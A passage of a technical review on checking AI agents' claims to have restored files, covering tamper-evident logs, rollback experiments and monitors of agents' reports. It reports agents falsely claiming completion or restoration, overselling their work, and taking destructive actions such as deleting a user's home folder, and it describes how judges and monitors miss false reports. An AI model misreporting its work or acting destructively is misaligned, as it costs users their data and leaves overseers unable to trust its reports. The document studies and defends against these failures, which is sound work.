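*h*₃ = *H*(*h*₂ ‖ *e*₃)

The first entry has no predecessor, so it needs a fixed starting value. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a simple log of this type that starts from "GENESIS", along with a program that recomputes the chain and reports the first mismatch.

Suppose someone edits *e*₃ so that the database seems to come from Thursday's backup. The recomputed hash no longer equals *h*₃, and the checking program reports an error at the third entry. But if the editor also replaces *h*₃ with the new hash, the chain passes. The logging program therefore sends a copy of *h*₃, as soon as it is computed, to a colleague, a public timestamping service or storage that doesn't allow overwriting. The editor can't change that copy, so the final hash in the forged chain won't match it.

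The outside copy also reveals other edits. Changing *e*₁ changes all three hashes. Deleting *e*₃ leaves a valid chain of two entries, but it ends in *h*₂ instead of *h*₃. Without an outside copy, the person who controls the log can rewrite all of it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a design for an agent permission system, acknowledges this limit for its own chain. Anyone can also rewrite entries added since the program last sent out a hash, so it should send one often.

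To confirm that an old entry belongs to a hash chain of a million entries, an auditor may have to recompute every hash after it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, arranged the entries in a growing Merkle tree instead, which reduces the work to about 20 hashes. Their design assumes that the program keeping the log may be dishonest, so auditors challenge it to prove that a given entry is still in the log and that the current log agrees with the version they saw earlier. This protects only entries made before the program became dishonest. In Crosby and Wallach's benchmarks, the tree handled more than 1,750 new entries and 8,000 audits per second, far more than a single agent needs.

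Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses these trees (Nordberg, 2014, *Auditable logs?*). A site's owner can search the logs for certificates that someone obtained in the site's name without permission.

### Why a valid chain can still have gaps

A hash chain shows whether someone altered or removed entries after the program logged them, but not whether the program failed to log something. If the harness in the example never logs the copy of Monday's backup, it computes only *h*₁ and *h*₂, sends *h*₂ to the outside party, and the log passes every check.

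Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the coding agent aider and then made aider falsify its own record. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain was still valid in all 28 runs.

Certificate Transparency discourages omissions from its logs. Major browsers reject a certificate that comes without a log operator's signed promise to include it, so an unlogged certificate is nearly useless. Agents' commands have no such safeguard by default, since an operating system will delete a folder whether or not the harness logs the command. An organization could add a similar safeguard by routing important actions through a gateway that logs each action before carrying it out.

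The alternative is to compare two logs written by different systems. In Zhao's hypothetical case, an agent's signed log is valid and lists three emails, but the company's mail gateway lists four from the same account. The comparison reveals the discrepancy but doesn't show whether the agent sent the fourth email outside its logged path, the log lost the entry, or a person used the account.

Dai and colleagues built such a second log for coding agents. A program outside the harness recorded all messages between the harness and the model, every process started and every file changed. Another program then compared this log with the harness's transcript, treating entries missing from the transcript as omissions and entries found only there as fabrications or rewrites. The researchers altered 66 transcripts in one place each, and the comparison program detected 64 of the alterations. It raised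 no false alarms about added or changed text in 84 unaltered transcripts. The researchers had fixed the rules before these runs. In an earlier test, they added some exceptions to the rules after seeing the data, and the number of false alarms depended heavily on those exceptions.

Another of their experiments is closer to a false restoration. The harness changed a failed test result to a pass before showing it to the model, which misled the model and put the false result in the recorded messages. An outside log had separately recorded the test program's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. A model that repeats a tool's false "restored" message is in a similar position, and a checker needs evidence from a lower level than the conversation to detect the error.

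The tests used five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes, so longer sessions may cause problems that the tests missed. If a harness never sends the last tool output back to the model, the outside log contains only the exit code for that tool call. The person who runs the outside log could also falsify it. The messages in the log can be checked against the model provider's copies. The researchers retrieved these copies for 708 model calls, and all matched.

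### Standards and tools for agent logs

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Lawmakers have postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Two formal standards on logging are nearly finished. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes common requirements and an information model for AI logs. The European draft EN 18229-1 covers what developers should log and is meant to support the Act, according to the German technical association VDE. Both apply to AI systems in general, not specifically to agents.

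Work on agents is at an earlier stage and consists mostly of drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a hash-chained record with 11 mandatory fields, including the time, the agent's identity, the type of action and the outcome. Sharif, the sole author, submitted a second version in August, but the IETF has not endorsed the proposal.

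The draft protects privacy by storing a hash of each tool call's parameters instead of the parameters themselves. The log would therefore show that the agent ran a copy command successfully, but not which file it copied, which is the most important information for checking a restoration. A checker who has the transcript can hash the command recorded there and see whether it matches the log, but without the transcript the log is of little use.

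A draft from an IETF working group on agent identity has a similar gap. It states that "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident", but Zhao points out that its minimum fields omit the details that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. Another draft, *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), aims to link the user's request, any delegation to other agents, the permissions and the resulting actions, which would help with work done by subagents.

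Some tools are already available. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, describes an open-source log that a software vendor runs and a customer can verify. Zorz writes that the vendor cannot edit the log, though a hash chain normally only makes edits detectable. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) stores the SHA-256 hash of a session log in an in-toto attestation. Anyone who receives the log can confirm that it has not changed since it was hashed, but not that the harness wrote it accurately.

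Infosecurity Magazine reports that TRACE, the Linux Foundation's standard, uses evidence signed by the computer's hardware. According to Decipher's *Linux Foundation Backs New TRACE AI Security Standard* (2026), TRACE is meant to help prove that AI agents handle sensitive data according to policy. Whether a file has its original contents is a separate question.

Retention rules can also remove evidence. *aiAuthZ* erases the contents of old entries but keeps their hashes, so the hash chain stays valid. A user who discovers a bad restoration after the erasure could still prove that the agent made a tool call and show whether the system allowed it, but could no longer read the command.

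### Linking each claim to an action

A closing message often combines several claims, and a checker can list them separately with the evidence for each. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) uses this approach. Each item contains one claim and points to a tool call, an event in the log or a value in the final state. An item can also record that a required action is missing, or that the log and the final state disagree. For the invented example, the list could look like this:

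| Claim implied by "everything has been restored" | Evidence in the log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The tracked files are back | Download from the server at 14:05, no later writes to them | Plausible, but needs a comparison with the old commit |
| The settings files are back | Four files with text from the model, no action for the other 15 | False |
| The database is back | Copy of Monday's backup at 14:11 | False unless nobody changed the data after Monday |

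The evidence has to match the claim closely. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) rejects evidence that only mentions the same file or tool. It also distinguishes attempting an action from succeeding, reading a file from modifying it, and claiming to have verified something from verifying it. For example, a log entry showing that the agent opened the database at 14:10 does not show that the agent restored it.

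The order of events also matters. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) links each claim to the steps before it and to an exact passage in a source, identified by its hash, position and wording. With such a record, a checker could easily have seen that the successful build in the Antigravity case ran before the agent damaged the files.

Yang and colleagues measured how often agents' reports fail this kind of check by comparing each claim in 435 work reports from SWE-chat with the transcript up to that point. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence. Transluce found a similar rate of overselling, 35%, but it also used SWE-chat, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the studies had used different data.

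FaithDetector uses GPT-6 Astra to check each claim against the transcript. It found 87% of the claims that human annotators had marked as unfaithful, and 91% of its warnings were correct. When given a one-sentence request instead, the same model found 60%, and 79% of its warnings were correct. FaithDetector's instructions were therefore a large improvement, but the comparison can't show which part of them helped.

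Some of FaithDetector's false alarms arose because it was stricter than the annotators. One agent reported that installing a package had created a certain file. The annotators accepted this because the installation had succeeded and normally creates that file, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had checked for the file. The stricter standard is better for restoration claims, because a command may not have had its usual effect.

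FaithDetector reads only the transcript, so it can't detect what the harness left out or what a script did without printing anything. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) describes a test system that records more. It uses channels the agents can't manipulate to log tool calls, resource access and messages between agents, and it takes snapshots of the environment before and after each run. A checker with the log and snapshots could compare the final files with the originals, then use the log to find the action that caused each difference.

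## Experiments on what a rollback brings back

In a few studies, researchers have tested restoration directly by changing files or records, undoing the change and examining the result. Most of these experiments are small and use invented projects, but the researchers usually know what the correct result is.

### Reverting an agent's own changes

If a user has edited the same project, an agent asked to undo its work should remove all of its own changes and none of the user's. OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes training against this, in which a simulated user made conflicting edits during each task and OpenAI rewarded the model for not reverting them. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on a new test of avoiding destructive actions, up from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex.

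An agent can do well on that test without being able to restore anything. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) therefore added two measures from long, difficult sessions, "perfect reversion" and "user work preserved". The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported both measures for the next model.

| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
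| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

Although GPT-5.3-Codex was better than its predecessor at avoiding destructive actions, it almost never reverted its own changes perfectly. Its training had rewarded it for leaving the user's edits alone during a task, but the reversion test requires a model to tell its own edits from the user's at the end. OpenAI trained the later models on this kind of reversion, so part of their improvement may not carry over to other kinds of repair.

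OpenAI does not publish the number of tasks or the exact scoring rules. The scores are probably shares of runs, and a perfect reversion probably requires the user's work to survive. If so, the share of runs in which the agent kept the user's work but did not perfectly revert its own changes fell from 35% with GPT-5.4 to 5% with GPT-5.5. The share in which the user lost work fell only from 47% to 43%. Most of the improvement would then have come from agents reverting their own changes more completely, not from better protection of the user's work. OpenAI chose difficult sessions, so these losses should be less common in ordinary use.

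OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses a changed version of the test and reports no reversion scores. The new version measures whether a model can finish a task without overwriting user changes that the testers insert during the task. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided overwriting them in 83% of cases, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5. Each model both avoided overwriting and completed the task correctly in 44% of cases. This combined score is more informative, because an agent that does nothing never overwrites anything. OpenAI had added cautionary instructions for earlier models but stopped relying on them with GPT-5.6, which may explain some of the drop from 88% to 83%.

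A high score on such a test doesn't rule out other kinds of damage. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases while running with full access and no sandbox. The model mishandled the variable that stores the home folder's location, then deleted the whole folder.

OpenAI measured how often GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra took destructive actions in simulated workplace applications. Without instructions about when to ask for approval, the rate was 2.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.0% for GPT-6 Astra. With those instructions, it was 0.0% for both. The tests did not measure how well the models repair damage.

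### Restoring a file that someone else has edited

Suppose an agent wrongly rewrites the first paragraph of a document, and a colleague then corrects the second. Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways for a program to undo the agent's edit:

- *Whole snapshot:* write the saved copy back, whatever has happened since.
- *Unchanged only:* write the saved copy back if the file is still exactly as the agent left it. Otherwise, leave the file alone for a person to decide.
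- *Three-way merge:* compare the file before the agent's edit, just after it and now. Remove the agent's edit and keep later ones, but leave the file alone if the two overlap.

They tried each method on four versions of a text file, which differed in their characters and line endings.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Whole snapshot | Unchanged only | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
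| A later edit to another paragraph | Later edit lost | No recovery, later edit kept | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| A later edit to the same line | Later edit lost | No recovery, later edit kept | No recovery, later edit kept |

All four versions gave the same result in every cell. In a fourth situation, the program could not save a copy beforehand, so it blocked the agent's edit. These 12 cases bring the total to 48 observations, 36 of which tested a recovery.

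Restoring the whole snapshot returned the original bytes in all 12 of its recoveries, but it destroyed the later edit in all eight cases that had one. The unchanged-only method never lost later work, but it completed only four of its 12 recoveries. The merge completed eight, also without losing later work, and was the best of the three in this test.

A merge can still produce a file that doesn't work, because it compares lines of text, not their meaning. For example, an agent might rename a function by mistake, and a colleague might then use the new name elsewhere in the file. Removing the agent's edit would restore the old name, and the colleague's code would fail. A user should therefore run the program's tests after a merge, even one that reported no conflict.

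Each method follows fixed rules, so four identical results show only that the type of characters and the line endings made no difference here. They do not establish a 100% success rate for files in general. An ordinary program performed the recoveries, so the results don't show which method an AI agent would choose.

### Undoing changes in Git and SQLite

Waghmare and Sufi also tested six existing tools that agents use to work with Git and SQLite. They ran 16 scenarios with two texts each, for 32 observations, and got the same results when they repeated the whole set.

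The usual way to undo a Git commit worked in the ordinary case. A *soft reset* moves the branch back by one commit but leaves the index and the files on disk unchanged. After the agent's commit and a soft reset, everything the researchers measured was the same as before the commit.

The method failed when the agent's commit had completed a merge. While a merge is unfinished, Git keeps small marker files that record which other branch is involved, and committing the merge deletes them. The soft reset restored the branch, the index and the project's files in both tests, but not the markers. Without them, the next commit will be an ordinary one, the history won't show that the two branches were merged, and Git may later try to combine the same changes again. Another procedure might restore the markers, but an agent that reported "the commit is undone, everything is as before" after a soft reset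 would be wrong.

A soft reset can also undo the wrong commit. If a colleague has committed since the agent did, moving the branch back one commit removes the colleague's commit from the branch's history and leaves the agent's mistake in place. The colleague's work is not lost, because the file stays on disk. The researchers prevented this with a program that checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest and stopped if it wasn't.

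In SQLite, deleting a table that the agent had just created restored the original structure and rows but left behind the empty internal table mentioned earlier. SQLite creates this table, called `sqlite_sequence`, to record the highest number used in tables with its AUTOINCREMENT option. It is harmless for most purposes, but Waghmare and Sufi class the action as compensable instead of restorable because of it.

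Changing a row was harder to undo, because the tool made each change permanent before it returned. SQLite's own rollback command then had nothing to reverse. The researchers instead saved the old value in advance and wrote it back on one condition. If an agent had changed a price from 10 to 1, for example, the repair could be:

`UPDATE prices SET price = 10 WHERE id = 7 AND price = 1`

If someone has since corrected the price to 12, the last condition is false and the command changes nothing. In the tests, this kind of command restored the old value when nobody else had changed the row, and otherwise left the row alone.

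When other people have been working on the same data, comparing the result with the original state can be misleading in both directions:

| Recovery | Matches the original state | Keeps the later work |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the agent's new table after a colleague has added a row to it | Yes | No |
| Reverse the agent's change to one row after a colleague has changed another row | No | Yes |
| Undo the latest commit after a colleague has committed | No | No |

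A comparison with the baseline passes the first recovery, which destroyed data, and fails the second, which did exactly what a user would want. A checker who knows that other people were working also needs to list their changes and expect the restored state to differ from the baseline only by those changes.

### Recovering an unsaved draft

The first recovery method someone tries can also affect whether something is recoverable. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web pages, closed the tabs and tried to get the text back in Chromium, Firefox and Safari.

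Opening the page's address again showed an empty text box in all three browsers unless the page had stored the draft permanently on the computer. Reopening the closed tab from the browser's history restored the whole draft in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Drafts in a rich-text editor were lost in every browser with both methods. If the page had stored only the first edit, Safari restored that older draft, which a user could easily mistake for the final one.

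An agent that reopened the address, saw an empty box and reported the draft as lost would have been wrong in two of the three browsers. The researchers automated Safari differently from the other two, so the results are not a fair ranking of browsers.

### Five ways a rollback can leave an inconsistent state

A rollback can restore everything within its recovery boundary correctly and still leave the agent in a situation that never existed before. Wu and colleagues describe five ways in which this happens:

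- *Incomplete coverage:* the snapshot leaves out something the agent will need. For example, the agent's notes say that a settings file passed a check, but the file is not in the snapshot and comes back from an old template.
- *Inconsistent parts:* the restored parts come from different moments, like the outdated test result in Cline's task history described earlier.
- *Changed surroundings:* the restored state depends on an outside fact that is no longer true, such as a list of recipients that still includes a former employee.
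- *Different replay:* the agent repeats the steps after the snapshot and gets another result. If it runs a random selection of tests, it may find a bug the first time and miss it the second.
- *Forgotten effects:* the rollback erases the agent's record of an action, but the effect of the action remains. An agent that requested a new access key may request another one, leaving the first key active and forgotten.

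To measure how common these failures are, the researchers ran an agent based on the model DeepSeek-v4 on 347 tasks from two benchmarks. They repeated every task on five systems, for a total of 1,735 runs. One of the systems was CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents. Like LangGraph, it saves only its own records. After each run, they restored a randomly chosen snapshot with the system's own mechanism. Language models then searched the records for possible failures and confirmed them against the restored state.

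| System | Incomplete coverage | Inconsistent parts | Changed surroundings | Different replay | Forgotten effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |
| All | 67% | 28% | 11% | 68% | 2% |

The first two columns are the most relevant to restoration, and their results closely follow the recovery boundaries. E2B, which saves the whole machine, had neither incomplete coverage nor inconsistent parts. LangGraph and CrewAI, which save only their own records, had the highest rates of incomplete coverage. Hermes and Cline often had inconsistent parts because they can restore files without the matching conversation. Hermes, for instance, restores the files from the chosen snapshot but undoes only the latest turn of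 the conversation.

"Different replay" is a weaker kind of failure. Language models often give different answers to the same input, and the researchers counted a run if any of three repetitions differed in a way that could change the outcome of the task, which is a low bar. A user who only wants the old files back, and doesn't ask the agent to continue, doesn't need to worry about this failure.

The rates also depend on when each system takes snapshots. E2B has no automatic schedule, so the researchers took a snapshot after every tool call. They warn against using the results to rank the systems by security. The rate of forgotten effects was low because few of the tasks involved outside services. An agent that sends emails or makes payments would probably have this problem more often. Wu and colleagues also showed that attackers can exploit some of these failures.

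A separate test examined whether an agent could avoid forgotten effects by changing the order in which it acted and recorded the action. The test used 96 workflows that made a payment, sent a message or changed a resource, and interrupted each one between the action and the snapshot that recorded it. When the agent acted first, recovery went wrong in 90 workflows, typically because the agent repeated the action. When it recorded the action first, recovery went wrong in 93, because the agent skipped an action that had never happened.

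Changing the order therefore doesn't solve the problem. A more reliable solution is for the agent to attach a unique number to each payment and for the outside service to ignore any second request with the same number. Without such a number, the agent should check the payment's status with the service before repeating anything or telling the user that it has undone the payment.

The agent's own wording can also become ambiguous after a rollback. The researchers found 1,357 phrases in the restored records whose meaning depended on the situation, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state". If an agent writes "restore the current version" in its notes and a rollback happens a day later, the phrase may refer to a different version. Including a commit ID or content hash in the notes avoids this ambiguity.

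### Choosing a valid version instead of the latest one

Many recovery programs restore the newest snapshot, which may already contain the mistake. Zhang and Liu give the example of an agent that saves an approved document and later an experimental edit that fails a required check. When the agent then runs into an error, restoring the newest snapshot brings back the rejected edit.

One experiment compared a procedure that always restores the latest version with one that restores the latest valid version. A version was valid if it had passed the required checks and no rule excluded it. In 12 scenarios, the latest version was valid, so both procedures chose it. In four others, the latest version was invalid. The first procedure chose it all four times, and the second never did.

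Both procedures restored their chosen version exactly, and in all four scenarios both ended with a document that passed the final check. The same happened in the 20 paired tests with real files mentioned earlier, where a language model repaired the document after each restoration and all 40 final documents passed. Neither a matching hash nor a correct final document showed that the first procedure had started from a rejected version.

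The final check in the file tests looked only for one required item, such as a heading or a citation, so a document could pass even if the rest of its text differed from the approved version. For some tasks, it is reasonable to say that the starting point doesn't matter if the final document is good. But someone who asked for the approved version back would want to know that a model had repaired a rejected one instead.

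A version can also become invalid without changing. Zhang and Liu tested cases in which an approval had expired, or in which nobody could tell whether an interrupted action had already taken effect. The correct response was to stop rather than continue automatically. Their program made the right decision in all 36 runs, 24 of which required it to stop.

The researchers wrote the rules and then tested whether the program followed them, so perfect scores are unsurprising. In practice, it's harder to find out which versions are valid. A user may have 20 snapshots and no record of which ones passed any check. They could test each one in a separate folder, working backwards from the latest snapshot made before the damage.

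### Checking a rebuilt machine before using it

Researchers who reuse a saved state many times need to know that each copy is usable. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how well agents continue work that another agent has wrongly declared complete. They collected the states that earlier agents had left and rebuilt each one so that several models could start from it.

The researchers used two methods. For programming tasks, they saved all the earlier agent's changes to the project as a patch and applied it to a fresh copy. For tasks that involved a whole machine, they replayed the earlier agent's commands in a fresh environment, then saved the files and running programs with CRIU. They accepted a rebuilt state if it passed these checks:

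1. The patch or the replay finished without failing.
2. The harness could connect to the machine, and an agent could run commands and work there.
3. The original tests ran to the end and gave a valid result.
4. The result was still a failure, as it had been for the earlier agent.

If a machine had a virtual computer running inside it, the researchers also checked that the virtual computer and its services still worked after the restore. Of 207 candidates, nine failed: three at the first check, three at the second, and three at the third or fourth. The failure rate was 3% for patches (5 of 170) and 11% for whole machines (4 of 37). These numbers are small, but a higher rate for whole machines is plausible because a replayed command may download a newer version of a program or depend on the time of day, while a patch contains the changes themselves.

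The third check is useful to anyone verifying a restoration. If a comparison program crashes, its error message doesn't show that the files differ, and an empty result doesn't show that they match, so the user has to confirm that the comparison ran.

The fourth check is weak evidence that the state is the same as before, because a state with a missing file would usually fail the tests too. A stronger check would compare which individual tests fail before and after rebuilding. This would work well for the programming tasks, where the typical state passed 98.4% of the tests. The paper does not report this comparison or a comparison of file hashes. The study needed only a usable state with unfinished work, which is not enough for a user who wants lost files back.

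### Measuring the restoration and the report together

None of these experiments measures both how accurately an agent restores something and how accurately it describes the result. Waghmare and Sufi used ordinary programs that made no claims to a user. Wu and colleagues examined the restored state but not what the agents said about it. OpenAI has tested reversion and false reports separately, with different tasks, so its results don't show how often a model falsely claims a perfect reversion.

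Zhang and Liu come closest, because they recorded both whether a run was marked "completed" and whether the final document was correct. In the 12 scenarios where both procedures chose the same version, every run of the simpler procedure was marked "completed", but two of the 12 documents failed the final check. The recovery program set this status, not a language model, so the result doesn't measure honesty. It shows that a user can receive a false "completed" status that no language model wrote.

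Every starting state in *SWE-Residual* came with a false claim of completion because Li and colleagues selected the states that way. One case shows that a report can be false even when the restored state is exactly what the researchers intended. Gemini 3.8 Flash started from a project that failed 11 hidden tests. It looked at the earlier agent's changes, ran the project's own tests, which passed, and finished without editing a file. In its closing message, it wrote, "I have implemented the requested encryption package."

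Better restoration reduces the number of false claims even if agents are no more honest. Suppose that agents report 80% of their failed reversions as successes and report all their successful ones accurately. At GPT-5.4's 18% rate of perfect reversion, the formula given earlier implies that 78% of its success messages would be false. At GPT-5.5's 52% rate, 42% would be false. The 80% is an assumption, and the reversion rates come from deliberately difficult sessions. If the agents admitted every failure, none of their success messages would be false at either reversion rate, but users would still lose as much work.

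## Who does the checking

Five kinds of checker can test a restoration claim. They work from different evidence, so they make different mistakes.

| Checker | What it works from | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its own context and any commands it runs | Checks the wrong thing or ignores the result |
| A second language model | The transcript, sometimes with tools | Trusts confident wording or rejects correct work |
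| A trained classifier | Word patterns, or the agent's internal activations | Raises false alarms and works poorly on unfamiliar tasks |
| A program | Files, databases and services | Passes any fault its test doesn't cover |
| A person | Whatever they take the time to look at | Stops looking |

### The agent itself

Most agents already check their work without being told to. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, ran ten models on 89 command-line tasks, three times each. In each run, they found the first point where the agent had a complete solution, rebuilt that state in a fresh environment and ran the official tests on it. They could then compare the test result with that of the agent's own check.

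The agents checked their first complete solution in 99.5% of cases. When a check reported an error, there was one 93% of the time. A passed check was much weaker evidence, because only 52% of the solutions that passed were correct.

| Model | First solutions that were correct | Wrong solutions the check caught | Passed solutions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 67% |
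| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 54% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% |
| Average of all ten | 32% | 61% | 52% |

Of 100 first solutions by GPT-5.5, about 49 were right, and 45 of those passed the model's own check. About 26 of the 51 wrong ones also passed, so more than a third of its passes were false. The small Qwen3.5-9B caught a larger share of its own errors, perhaps because they were more obvious, but its passes were less reliable because so few of its solutions were right. The checks still improved the work, raising average success from 32% for the first solutions to 57% at the end of the runs. Newer models may do better.

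Longer reasoning does not guarantee a better check. Advani measured an average of 1,274 characters of reasoning in Qwen3-Max-Thinking's false successes, compared with 486 for other models. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's reasoning consisted of arguments that the task was complete, not checks of whether it was.

Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, show how a check can go wrong. They asked agents based on seven models to copy a file to another site in a live data service, where changes take time to spread. In 23 of 56 runs, the file did not arrive within 30 seconds, and in 21 of those the agent still reported the copy as complete. The agent had checked the service first in 20 of the 21. Six agents saw nothing at the destination and reported success anyway. Five relied on a message that the transfer job had started. Four read the total size of the folder and mistook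 it for the file's size. An agent that counts 985 files in a restored folder and reports that everything is back makes a similar mistake.

The researchers also tested whether telling an agent to verify helps. One group of agents got only the original request, while the other also got the exact destination, the deadline and an instruction to keep checking until the file arrived or time ran out. Failures fell from 23 of 56 runs in the first group to 8 in the second. The first group reported all 23 of its failures as complete, and the second reported 6 of its 8. The extra instructions are worth giving, mainly because they prevent failures, but an agent that still fails will probably claim success. Because the second group also got the exact destination, the experiment can't show how much the instruction to check contributed.

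A user should ask for the full output of an agent's check, because the agent's description of it is not enough. The prompts in OverclaimBench asked agents to report how they had scoped their reviews, but Smyth and colleagues still found 80% of the incomplete reviews misleading.

### A second model

A model that did not do the work may judge it better, even from the same evidence. *RUIBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents control robots, reports that 71% of Codex's failed attempts and 82% of Claude Code's ended in a claim of completion. A fresh judge, shown the final camera images the agents had already received, recognised 81% of Codex's false claims and 70% of Claude Code's. For Codex, the judge was the same underlying model with an empty context. These figures cover only false claims, so they don't show how often the judge would reject a true one.

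Judges that read transcripts did much worse in Advani's results. Five models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) judged runs from tau2-bench, the customer service benchmark, under five types of prompt. One prompt gave the judge a checklist, one had it review the run turn by turn, and one left out the agent's closing message.

Advani scored the judges by AUROC, the probability that a checker rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. A perfect checker scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The best result across all judges and prompts was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message. Giving it the full task specification did not help (0.63).

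The judges took confident wording as evidence of success, rating runs with words such as "successfully" as more complete than runs in which the agent admitted a problem, whatever had happened. Advani compared pairs of failed runs in which one agent claimed success and the other admitted failure, and the judges were more suspicious of the honest agent in at least 70% of pairs. The judges also did badly on AppWorld, where they saw only a list of the agent's actions. Their best score there was 0.54, and they tended to read a long list as a sign of success.

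All five judges are now old. Orzechowski and colleagues used a newer one, Claude Sonnet 5, and it made the opposite mistake. It accepted none of the 23 failed copies, but it also did not accept 20 of the 33 successful ones. In a second task, in which agents had to delete a file from every site, it accepted none of the 40 successful deletions. This was partly because an answer that the researchers' program could not read counted as no verdict. But a transcript may also lack the evidence the judge needs, for example when a copy command prints nothing.

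Newer judges do better at checking whether the transcript supports a claim. FaithDetector, the GPT-6 Astra checker described earlier, found most of the claims that human annotators had marked as unfaithful. Comparing this result with Advani's doesn't show how much judges have improved, because the tasks were different. FaithDetector and the annotators worked from the same transcripts, whereas Advani's judges had to infer the state of a database they could not see.

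A judge's accuracy depends on what it is shown and what it is told to check. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Some faults left the agent's final reply unchanged. A small judge given only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the matching fault-free runs just as often because its input was identical. When the judge was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all the faulty runs and none of the fault-free ones. Tests of a judge for restoration claims should therefore include successful restorations as well as failed ones.

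A judge with tools to inspect the files or database can still defer to someone else's opinion. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four judge models such tools and then added a false note that an expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied and then failed the run anyway. In most of the two Claude judges' reversals, the judge likewise reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note.

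With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, adding one line telling it not to rely on earlier verdicts cut the overturned verdicts from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the cases in which the note corrected a wrong verdict from 30% to 12%. The researchers did not test an agent's own claim of success as the note, and they found that notes predicting failure were usually more persuasive than notes predicting success. Still, leaving the agent's claim that "everything has been restored" out of what the judge reads is a sensible precaution.

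### A trained classifier

Advani also trained simple programs to recognise false successes. The main one scores each run by counting its words and pairs of words, giving more weight to the rarer ones. On tasks it had not seen in training, its AUROC was 0.83. It takes about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

A company could use such a classifier to decide which runs a person should review. When it flagged 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, while the best judge caught 13%. Suppose agents send 1,000 success messages, 70 of which are false. A reviewer who reads the 100 with the highest scores will find about 50 of the 70 false messages, and the other 50 or so flags will be false alarms.

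The share of flags that were correct, 58% for the judge and 50% for the classifier, can't be compared directly because the two were tested on different mixes of runs. About 45% of the runs in the judge's test were false successes, against about 7% in the classifier's. Each of these proportions is the share of runs flagged times the share of flags that were correct, divided by the share of false successes caught. If the judge worked equally well on the classifier's mix, it would flag about 80 of the 1,000 messages to catch nine false ones, so only about 11% of its flags would be correct.

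The classifier depends on the vocabulary of its training data. When it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to 0.67. A simpler version recovered to about 0.8 with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, but few users have that many labelled restoration claims. Wording can also cause errors. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, about a fifth to a quarter of the verdicts changed.

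In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the agent's *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They collected 3,210 runs from three small open models. In many of the tasks, a file or tool the agent needed was unavailable. People labelled a run unfaithful if the agent claimed to have completed such a task without disclosing the problem.

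For each run, MCAIR takes the activations at the first step, the last few steps before the report, and the report itself. A simple statistical model turns them into a risk score. The score's AUROC was 0.91 to 0.93, compared with 0.83 to 0.84 for the best language model judge. The judges were DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, so MCAIR's advantage over current judges may be smaller.

MCAIR can also calculate its risk score while the agent is still working. When the risk was high, it prompted the agent to review its evidence and correct any unsupported claim. This cut the share of unfaithful runs by an average of 41 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B instructed to be honest, the share fell from 33% to 10%. The main experiments did not include an agent that reviewed its evidence every time, so they can't separate the benefit of the risk score from that of the extra review.

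The method needs access to the model's activations. Someone who runs an open model on their own hardware has that access, but a user of Claude Code or Codex does not, so only Anthropic or OpenAI could offer such a monitor for those products. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on models that large. It estimates whether the report matches what the agent did, not whether the files are correct, so an agent that restores the wrong backup by mistake might get a low risk score.

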